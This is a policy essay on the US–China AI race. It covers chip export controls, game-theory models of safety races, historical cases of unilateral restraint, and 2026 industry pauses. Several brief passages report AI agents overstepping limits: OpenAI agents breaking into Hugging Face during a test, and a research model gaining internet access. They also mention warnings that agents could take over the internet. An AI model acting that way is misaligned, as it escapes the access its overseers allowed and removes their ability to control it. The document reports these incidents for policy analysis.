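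Restricting the rental of computing power could similarly make chip smuggling more attractive. Renting was convenient, and most companies believed it was legal. The Bureau had once advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and it had lobbied for the bill on remote access as if it lacked the authority to restrict renting. It now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has broken its rules since 2023.

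The department has since put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, complained that the listing lacks a special designation that would extend it to chips made abroad, as most Nvidia chips are. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that other rules already cover the most powerful of those chips. The case of one suspected smuggler does not show how many chips reach China through smuggling.

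Chinese companies will not lose their rented capacity at once either. Data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips there, where American authorities would at least find it easier to monitor its activity.

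The controls have helped China's chipmakers by giving them almost the whole domestic market. Paul Triolo, the technology consultant, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia and that domestic factories cannot meet demand, but he thinks this could start to change in 2027. Bessent believes that China's chips are "probably many years behind". Both could be right, because a country can partly make up for weaker chips by producing more of them.

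### More time, or less cooperation?

In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Washington to keep its export limits on chips and chipmaking machines so that American laboratories could use part of their lead to work on safety. The limits work without China's agreement and whether Chinese laboratories are reckless or merely fast, so supporters do not need the accusation to be true.

Washington could also offer to loosen its controls in return for commitments on AI safety. Biden's 2025 rule offered chips and models to buyers that accepted safety and security conditions, but it was not meant to benefit China. So far the Trump administration has relaxed its restrictions in return for rare earths and a 25 per cent fee. It has not announced any deal that gives China chips in return for a promise about AI safety.

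Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told NPR that the United States and China each want to be sure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". Beijing therefore has reason to pursue independence and to suspect any proposal that would leave it permanently behind. An agreement to slow down at the same time would do that by preserving whatever lead the United States has. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

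Talks have continued as the restrictions mounted, so Lee's concern does not fully explain what has happened. In September, the month of the distillation advisory, the two governments agreed on a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. In November China's foreign ministry complained that the limits on renting chips violated earlier understandings, and promised "necessary measures". Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week and agreed that humans should make major military decisions.

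Those agreements required little of either side, and the leaders have not explained how anyone would check the promise about military decisions. China has not yet had to decide whether to accept a more demanding condition, such as foreign inspectors in its laboratories, while Washington withholds chips. Offering more chips might make China more willing to accept, but it would also give up some of the time that Amodei wants. The offer will be worth less to China as Chinese factories improve. If Triolo is right about 2027, Washington has only about a year in which it can expect to get much in return.

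## What models of a race say about restraint and information

Amodei wants American laboratories to use part of their lead to work on safety. If they did, Chinese laboratories might slow down too, or they might use the time to catch up. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It cannot predict which the Chinese laboratories would do, but it can show what each side would have to want, believe and know before it matched the other's restraint, and how an accusation could affect that decision.

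### Two games

Suppose countries A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

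In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 10 if both held back. If A holds back anyway, B still has no reason to do the same.

In the assurance game, the payoff from racing alone is only 2. A still races if it expects B to race, but it holds back if it expects B to hold back. One side's restraint can therefore lead the other to hold back too, provided the other side believes in it. With these payoffs, A will hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that B will.

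An accusation can prevent joint restraint in an assurance game without turning the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose officials persuade A that B is so reckless that holding back alone would give A a payoff of −40 instead of 0. A still prefers joint restraint to any other outcome, but it now has to be about 84 per cent sure that B will hold back before it does so itself.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the assurance payoffs for a race to build AI far beyond human ability. They start from racing advocates' premise that the first country to build such AI would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a country close to succeeding gives its rivals a reason to attack first. It may also lose control of the AI, which would be stronger than any army, or lose its democracy to whoever runs the project. Given these risks, a country has little to gain from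 racing while its rivals hold back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma instead, because it measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The argument for this omission is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a later one.

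Even a government that fears disaster may race if it expects its rival to. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in loss of control. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build the technology, with equally bad results. It goes ahead because the first risk is smaller. It would stop if checks brought the risk from China below 10 per cent, or if it came to put the risk from its own project above 20 per cent.

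### A race between two teams

Real developers can choose how much safety to give up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016, built a model of that choice. For two teams that know each other's ability, it works like this:

1. The leader's ability exceeds the follower's by D. Each team picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
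2. A team's speed is its ability minus its safety, and the faster team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
3. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e. The number e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the loser does not mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster). In a disaster both get 0.

Suppose the leader chooses s. To overtake, the follower has to choose slightly less than s − D, and that is also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back only if

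s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ D/e.

A leader that wants to win can choose a safety level of at most D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the safety limit is 0.5, so even the leader's AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real risk. Suppose the leader alone raises its safety level to 0.7. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5, whereas waiting would give it 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It therefore overtakes. The winning AI is no safer than before, and the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

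### What an accusation changes

Accusations can change this calculation. If officials convince the follower that the leader's victory would mean subjugation, enmity rises. Doubling enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the limit to 0.25.

They may instead convince the follower that the leader's AI is out of control. Armstrong and colleagues do not include false beliefs, but they are easy to add. Let the follower believe that the leader's AI is only half as safe as it really is. Letting the leader win now seems to be worth only 0.5(1 − e)s, and the limit becomes

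s ≤ D/(1 − 0.5(1 − e)) = 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29.

The leader therefore has to be careless because the follower believes a false charge that it already is. If the leader does not realise what the follower believes and keeps its safety level at 0.5, the follower overtakes it with a level just under 0.3, which is about as dangerous.

| Situation | Leader's highest safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
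| Lead 0.2, enmity 0.4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Enmity doubles | 0.25 | 75% |
| Follower thinks the leader's AI is half as safe as it is | 0.29 | 71% |
| Lead doubles | 1.00 | 0% |
| Lead and enmity both double | 0.50 | 50% |

The last two rows are relevant to export controls. Amodei hopes that a longer lead will give more time for safety, and in this model it has exactly that effect as long as enmity stays the same. If the measures that double the lead also double the follower's enmity, they bring no benefit.

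An accusation of recklessness does the most damage between rivals who are not yet bitter enemies. At an enmity of 0.8, the same false belief lowers the limit only from 0.25 to 0.22. At an enmity of 1 it makes no difference, because the follower already considers losing as bad as a disaster.

It also matters who believes the charge. The follower's temptation to cut safety limits how much restraint the leader can show, so in a race that the United States leads, the damage comes from what China believes about American AI. American beliefs about Chinese AI matter if the leader is considering letting the follower win. With a lead of only 0.1 and enmity of 0.4, racing gives the leader 0.25. If the leader could bind itself to complete safety and the follower could see this, the follower would win with safety of just under 0.9, the leader would get about 0.54, and both would be better off. But a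 leader that thinks the follower's AI would be only a third as safe as that expects just 0.18, so it keeps racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related result, the "Saviour's Trap", in which rivals disagree about how safe AI will be. A companion analysis attributes the disagreement to how much each side has invested in safety research, so it can arise even when both sides are rational. A developer that has worked harder on safety can sincerely conclude that it must develop AI first.

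### When rivals know more about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. They drew each team's ability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that ability counts for much more than skipping precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
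|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Two teams in the first of these races might have abilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own ability, the better team thinks it will probably win and chooses a safety level of 0.95. If it can see that its rival is just behind, it chooses 0.1 instead. A team that knows only that it is weak will also choose low safety, but it wins only if the other team is weak too. Two teams are close in ability more often than they are both weak, so this race is more dangerous when teams can see each other's abilities.

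In the third row, where rivals are less hostile and can gain a lot by skipping precautions, openness is instead safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is safer still. Adding teams makes most races more dangerous, which is a reason to count the competing companies in each country as well as the two governments.

Evidence about safeguards works differently from the information about ability discussed so far. A leader that could prove its AI was as safe as it claimed would correct the false belief in the earlier example and raise the limit from 0.29 back to 0.5. The same openness would hurt a leader whose safeguards were worse than its rival thought.

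The danger of openness about ability also depends on an assumption that the faster team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A team with speed k₁ beats one with speed k₂ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m measures decisiveness, or how surely a small advantage brings victory. With a speed advantage of 0.2, the faster team wins 73 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the 2013 result for two teams.

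When luck matters more, a team gains less by skipping precautions, even if its rival is close. In one simulated race with high enmity, openness was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above 6. Below 6, openness was safer because teams that see they are far apart compete less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add to the danger. Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" is a claim of this kind. It makes the race seem more decisive and losing it seem worse.

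Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take more risks. This version fits recent events better, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won a race.

### A laggard that still has a chance

In the 2013 model, a bigger lead always makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found conditions under which a bigger lead makes the race more dangerous. In their model, two countries gradually learn how to build a powerful technology. At each step a country can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

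A country that is behind can match a given level of performance only by using its most advanced version of the technology, which it understands poorly. In one illustration, each such attempt has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the country catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, and the risk falls to 1 per cent. A close race is therefore safer if the trailing country hates losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning. If it minds losing less or its inferior technology is poor, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

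The two models' results differ because of what a laggard can do. In the 2013 model it can win only by being faster, while in the 2022 model either side may succeed at any step, however far behind it is. If AI is more like the 2022 model, export controls that leave China behind but still capable could put it in the most dangerous position. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may work better than helping the laggard, which they do not recommend. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in their model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe development to falling behind.

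Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can also make a race more dangerous. At an enmity of 0.3, in the safest stable outcome, neither country deploys the most capable version if the risk of deploying it is above about 20 per cent, and both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the chance of disaster. Further improvements would reduce that chance, because both countries would already be deploying the most capable version.

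A leader might also give a laggard an incentive to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither side needs an outside enforcer, because each loses the benefits if it breaks the pact.

### When a rival returns a slowdown

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Two states each choose to pause or race towards AI far beyond human ability, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage. C can be larger than 1, since no victory could make up for extinction.

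For two equally capable states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × 0.5 − 1.

It pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × 0.5 − 1.

B measures how much racing improves a state's chances against a pausing rival, and it is 1.5 in the case of low technological uncertainty. The thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9 if the winner takes everything (W = 1), and fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7.

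Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be as bad as victory would be good, so C is 1. If W is 0.7, they are in an assurance game, in which each would pause if the other did. If officials then persuade them that losing would be total defeat, W rises to 1 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would pause even if the other did. The danger from AI is the same in both cases.

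A general warning about AI raises C and makes a pause more attractive. An accusation that emphasises a rival's ambitions raises W and makes a pause less attractive. The model cannot represent a charge that one side is more reckless, because it assigns both racing states the same 15 per cent risk. It does allow one side to pause while the other races. With W at 1, C at 2 and a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader would pause on its own, but the laggard would race to overtake it.

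Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite petitions, polls and the safety institutes created from 2023 to 2025. These are better evidence of public concern than of what officials would give up for safety. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on such AI, but anyone can check the formulas.

These states decide only once, but real developers can watch each other and respond, so the threat of a future race can restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, which are all they care about. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United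 States and China.

Whether firms can sustain a slowdown or keep racing depends on the risk of racing. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the top speed. If the risk is below 0.5, firms that start level with safety research cannot sustain a slowdown in which each reacts only to the current state of the race. If the risk is above 1, permanent racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even against a rival that never slows.

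When the risk is between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last. At a risk of 0.9, suppose a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe and the leader was right to slow down. If the rival never slows, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Only the rival's strategy differs between the two cases, so an accusation can do harm simply by convincing a leader that its rival would never slow down.

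Secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can hide its newest AI for a fixed time before release, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. The less dangerous the firms think AI is, the shorter this delay must be for a joint slowdown to survive. If the risk above the safety line is a constant 0.9, the delay can be at most about 0.61 of the model's time units. (In one unit, a firm racing alone multiplies its profits about sevenfold.) At a risk of 0.7 the limit falls to 0.20, and at 1 or above there is no limit on the delay.

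This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that knowing a rival's ability can be dangerous. In the 2013 model, however, teams choose once and use what they know only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Here they can also use it to detect and punish cheating, which gives them a reason to keep their promises.

Governments may still refuse to show each other enough to verify restraint. Katzke and Futerman discuss a trade-off in arms control, in which more revealing inspections are better at proving compliance but risk exposing military secrets. They expect that a project to build AI far beyond human ability would need data centres too large to hide, and that even imperfect checks would be enough because both sides would gain so much from restraint. They are much less hopeful about controlling AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable. This is a serious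 problem for a slowdown at today's laboratories, where the same models serve ordinary customers and armies.

A country could also try to lower its rival's enmity by promising not to abuse a victory. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This restraint differs from slowing down, but in the 2013 model it would help in the same way as a longer lead. If it cut enmity from 0.8 to 0.4, the leader could be twice as safe.

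Such a promise is hard to believe. A country that expects overwhelming power has little to fear from a damaged reputation, so an aggressive government could make the promise, wait and then break it. A sincere government may also lose an election or change its mind once it has the power. Patell and Guest propose measures ranging from public promises to technical limits on the AI itself. They think even these would probably not fully reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would gain such power and want to use it. If the adversary doubts either point, or expects to catch up later, less reassurance may be enough to keep it from attacking first.

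## What happened when one side held back

Rivals have sometimes matched one side's restraint within days. In other cases, restraint was followed by a surprise series of nuclear tests or a secret weapons programme. In 2026 there was no public sign that any Chinese laboratory had slowed down because an American one had. The historical cases are hard to interpret, because a government that stops soon after its rival may have wanted to stop anyway.

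### Stopping nuclear tests

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one. They went ahead with 35 explosions that spring and summer, and the Soviets resumed testing at the end of September.

President Eisenhower made a more successful offer in August. He said the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to start, if the Soviet Union also stopped. The Soviets set off two more bombs in the first days of November. After that, none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

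Each side could detect most explosions from tremors in the ground and radioactive dust in the air. Very small ones escaped notice, and the American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields during the moratorium. Neither side could reliably see the other preparing to test. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and by early November it had exploded more than 50 devices, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States began small underground tests two weeks after the announcement but was not ready to start a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962. President Kennedy said that spring that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

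The moratorium worked as long as both governments preferred it to testing. When Khrushchev changed his mind, he had a head start of some months because the United States had held back.

### Osgood's small steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a safer way to make such offers in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government that follows it proceeds like this:

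1. It announces that it is starting a series of steps to reduce tension.
2. It describes each step in advance and invites the rival to respond, without making the step depend on a response.
3. It carries out the step on schedule, in a way that the rival can check, and keeps going for a while even if nothing comes back.
4. It keeps enough weapons to defend itself, so that no single step could ruin it.
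5. If the rival responds, the next step is a little bigger. If the rival takes advantage, the government retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position and then tries again.

The steps have to be small because the rival may not respond. Suppose two countries in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each get 1 point a round while they compete and 3 while they cooperate. A country that cooperates alone gets 0 for that round, so it loses 1 point by making the first concession. If the rival responds and they then cooperate for ten rounds, the country gains 20 points. The concession is worth making if there is at least a 5 per cent chance of a response. If the country would lose 10 points instead, the chance would have to be at least 50 per cent.

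The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in two computer tournaments around 1980. Fourteen entrants sent programs to the first and 62 to the second. "Tit for tat," which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. But once two tit-for-tat players are both retaliating, they never stop. Osgood's strategy gives one of them a reason to cooperate first.

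Psychologists also tested the idea on people, usually students who played such games against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had fixed. In a 1978 experiment by Svenn Lindskold and Michael Collins, Osgood's strategy drew more cooperation than tit for tat. Kindness without any threat of retaliation did worse. In a 1965 experiment by Gerald Shure and colleagues, many people exploited an opponent who was a committed pacifist. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how much of a fixed total was at stake in each game. Players did best when most of the money was at stake in the second game, which supports Osgood's advice to start small.

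The students risked a few dollars at most and could see each other's moves at once. A government may need months to discover that its rival has cheated, and by then it may have lost something it cannot regain.

Kennedy came close to following Osgood's advice, despite what he had said about moratoriums. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. A breach would have been easy to detect. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full. Within days Moscow dropped its objection to UN observers in Yemen, and Washington dropped an objection about Hungary's UN delegation. Khrushchev said he would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline on 20 June, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

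The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called these months "the Kennedy experiment", but the effect of Kennedy's restraint can't be separated from other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Each country had just completed a large series of atmospheric tests and had little to lose from a pause. Khrushchev had also agreed to receive Western negotiators shortly before the speech. Kennedy's announcement probably hastened a deal that both men already wanted. The treaty did not ban underground testing, and both countries carried out more nuclear tests after it than before.

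### A germ programme that grew in secret

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. By 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. Nixon's advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and he expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. He was also glad to discourage a kind of weapon that poorer countries could afford.

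Publicly, Moscow responded well. It had insisted that any ban cover chemical weapons too, but it dropped that demand in 1971 and the next year signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no provision for inspections. Around the same time, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a much larger programme and hid a good part of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

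The Soviet programme dated back to the 1920s, so American restraint did not start it. The expansion owed much to scientists who told the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that Soviet biology had to catch up. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better.

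The Americans may have encouraged this mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that US double agents had fed Moscow false reports that a secret programme was continuing. If so, one part of the US government was giving up the weapons while another was telling the Soviets that the country had kept them. A country's restraint gives a rival no reason to hold back if the rival cannot see it or has been told not to believe it.

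### Eight days in 1991

The most successful case began with a fear that the other side would lose control of its weapons. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break up. It had many thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and nobody could be sure who would soon control them.

On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced cuts to the US nuclear arsenal rather than demanding that Moscow secure its own. The United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and take its bombers off constant alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an agreement.

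Gorbachev answered on 5 October with much the same list and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. He also promised to cut long-range warheads further than a recent treaty required. Neither side could inspect the other's cuts. Years later, American officials complained that Russia had not finished its cuts, which Russia denied, but nobody doubts that it moved and dismantled thousands of weapons.

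Gorbachev's reply followed Bush's list point by point, which is good evidence that Bush's restraint affected Gorbachev's decision. But the restraint succeeded so quickly because Gorbachev, like Bush, wanted the weapons out of republics that might soon be independent, and Bush's offer let him withdraw them without appearing to give in.

### A pledge about satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind, and other countries could detect a breach from the debris. The United States gave up little, because it had last shot down a satellite in 2008 and knew how to do it again.

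More than 30 countries later made the same promise, though most of them had no such missile. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting it. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

No country openly destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after the American pledge, but that is weak evidence that the pledge worked. China, India and Russia had carried out one debris-producing test each in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. At that rate, there is about a 55 per cent chance of no test in any three-year period, even without a pledge. Meanwhile, according to American officials, Russia was working on a nuclear weapon that would attack satellites from orbit. The pledge helped to establish a norm among countries that were already sympathetic, but had no visible effect on the ones it was meant to influence.

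### September 2026

Most of what Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in his essay of 12 September required other people's agreement, and he made only one promise that did not: Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on common limits, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

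He wanted this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He warned that agents with similar aims but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He was not asking anyone to stop training models.

Besides the existing chip controls on China, Amodei also wanted stronger protection against model theft and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Under his plan, American companies would slow down by no more than their lead over China.

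Dario Amodei's American competitors answered first. Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Politicians were less receptive. On 13 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government started to regulate AI development, according to *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). The next day President Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KDLL reports. He also told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint.

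China replied on the same day as Trump. Asked about Amodei's essay, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He was milder on 15 September, when, according to Rediff, he said that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and that no country or company could solve the problem alone. He wanted the United Nations to take the main role. The two statements are compatible, since a government can accept that AI is dangerous and still reject a plan that would keep it in second place.

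Johnson also qualified his position that day, telling reporters that companies could slow down if they wanted to but "we cannot have a moratorium", because the United States would lose its edge to China. He rejected an international regulator too, although he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). His argument applies to a compulsory American halt that China does not join. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which was supposed to end before the American lead ran out.

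Chinese commentators saw little difference between the two Americans. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times on 16 September, reported that experts thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China's AI and preserve US dominance. The newspaper may have chosen experts who held this view, but if Chinese officials shared it, they would have seen an American slowdown as a change of tactics and had no reason to match it.

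### "Speed up"

Chinese industry's clearest reply came on 17 September, when Huawei's Eric Xu questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough yet to show the risks Americans described. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he told reporters in Shanghai that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they felt those risks too. He added that they had to balance development against risk.

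A trailing laboratory has a reason to wait before it slows down. Suppose that AI becomes hard to control at a certain level of ability, and that American laboratories slow down just before they reach it. A Chinese laboratory six months behind could continue at full speed for six months before it faced the same danger, so its failure to slow down at once would not show that it never would. The Americans would learn whether it would slow down only when it reached the same point, and by then they would have used up the lead that made slowing down acceptable to them.

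Xu also has a commercial interest in developers hurrying, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment and would sell more of it. But he said on the same day that Huawei could not make enough to meet demand, so Chinese developers could not have sped up much on his advice.

### Pauses inside American companies

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI took these measures to fix problems and did not offer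 them to Chinese companies as a first step toward mutual restraint. Outsiders mostly had to rely on its own account of what had stopped.

Anthropic presented its own delay more like one of Osgood's steps. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described several actions as a demonstration of principles that Amodei wanted Congress to make law. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems.

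Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it accepted delays when new shareholders expected growth.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that a delay of at least six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working. They can test ideas on smaller models, and the big training run benefits from what they have learned when it starts.

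Limits on using new models for research, such as the 14-day wait, may slow AI more than a late start to one training run does. According to Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

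The project would go much further and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. Under its plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that worries about China are a weaker objection to a pause.

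The project's pause would be a much stronger signal than Anthropic's six-week delay, but it breaks Osgood's rule about small steps. If China carried on, the United States would have lost part of its lead finding that out. Anthropic's delay is so short that a rival could reasonably ignore it.

Even the promise of evaluators has been hard to keep in full. Companies have let them in, but thezvi writes that they have not given them quite the access an employee has, because they want to protect their intellectual property. A Chinese developer cannot send anyone inside, so it would find it even harder to check whether Anthropic's researchers had slowed down.

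### Late for other reasons

In the same weeks, Z.ai, a leading Chinese laboratory, missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another, Moonshot AI, had been releasing a major model every six months. It now expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

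Practical obstacles, rather than a decision to match American restraint, seem to explain the slowdown in Chinese releases. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot said that better American defences against distillation had helped to hold up Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and that the November rule on renting chips abroad threatened to delay both companies' next models. These sources were anonymous, but the companies' behaviour supports their account. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, and Moonshot looked for computing power in Europe, which a laboratory that had decided to slow down would be unlikely to do. Z.ai's delay also became public four days before Anthropic announced its own.

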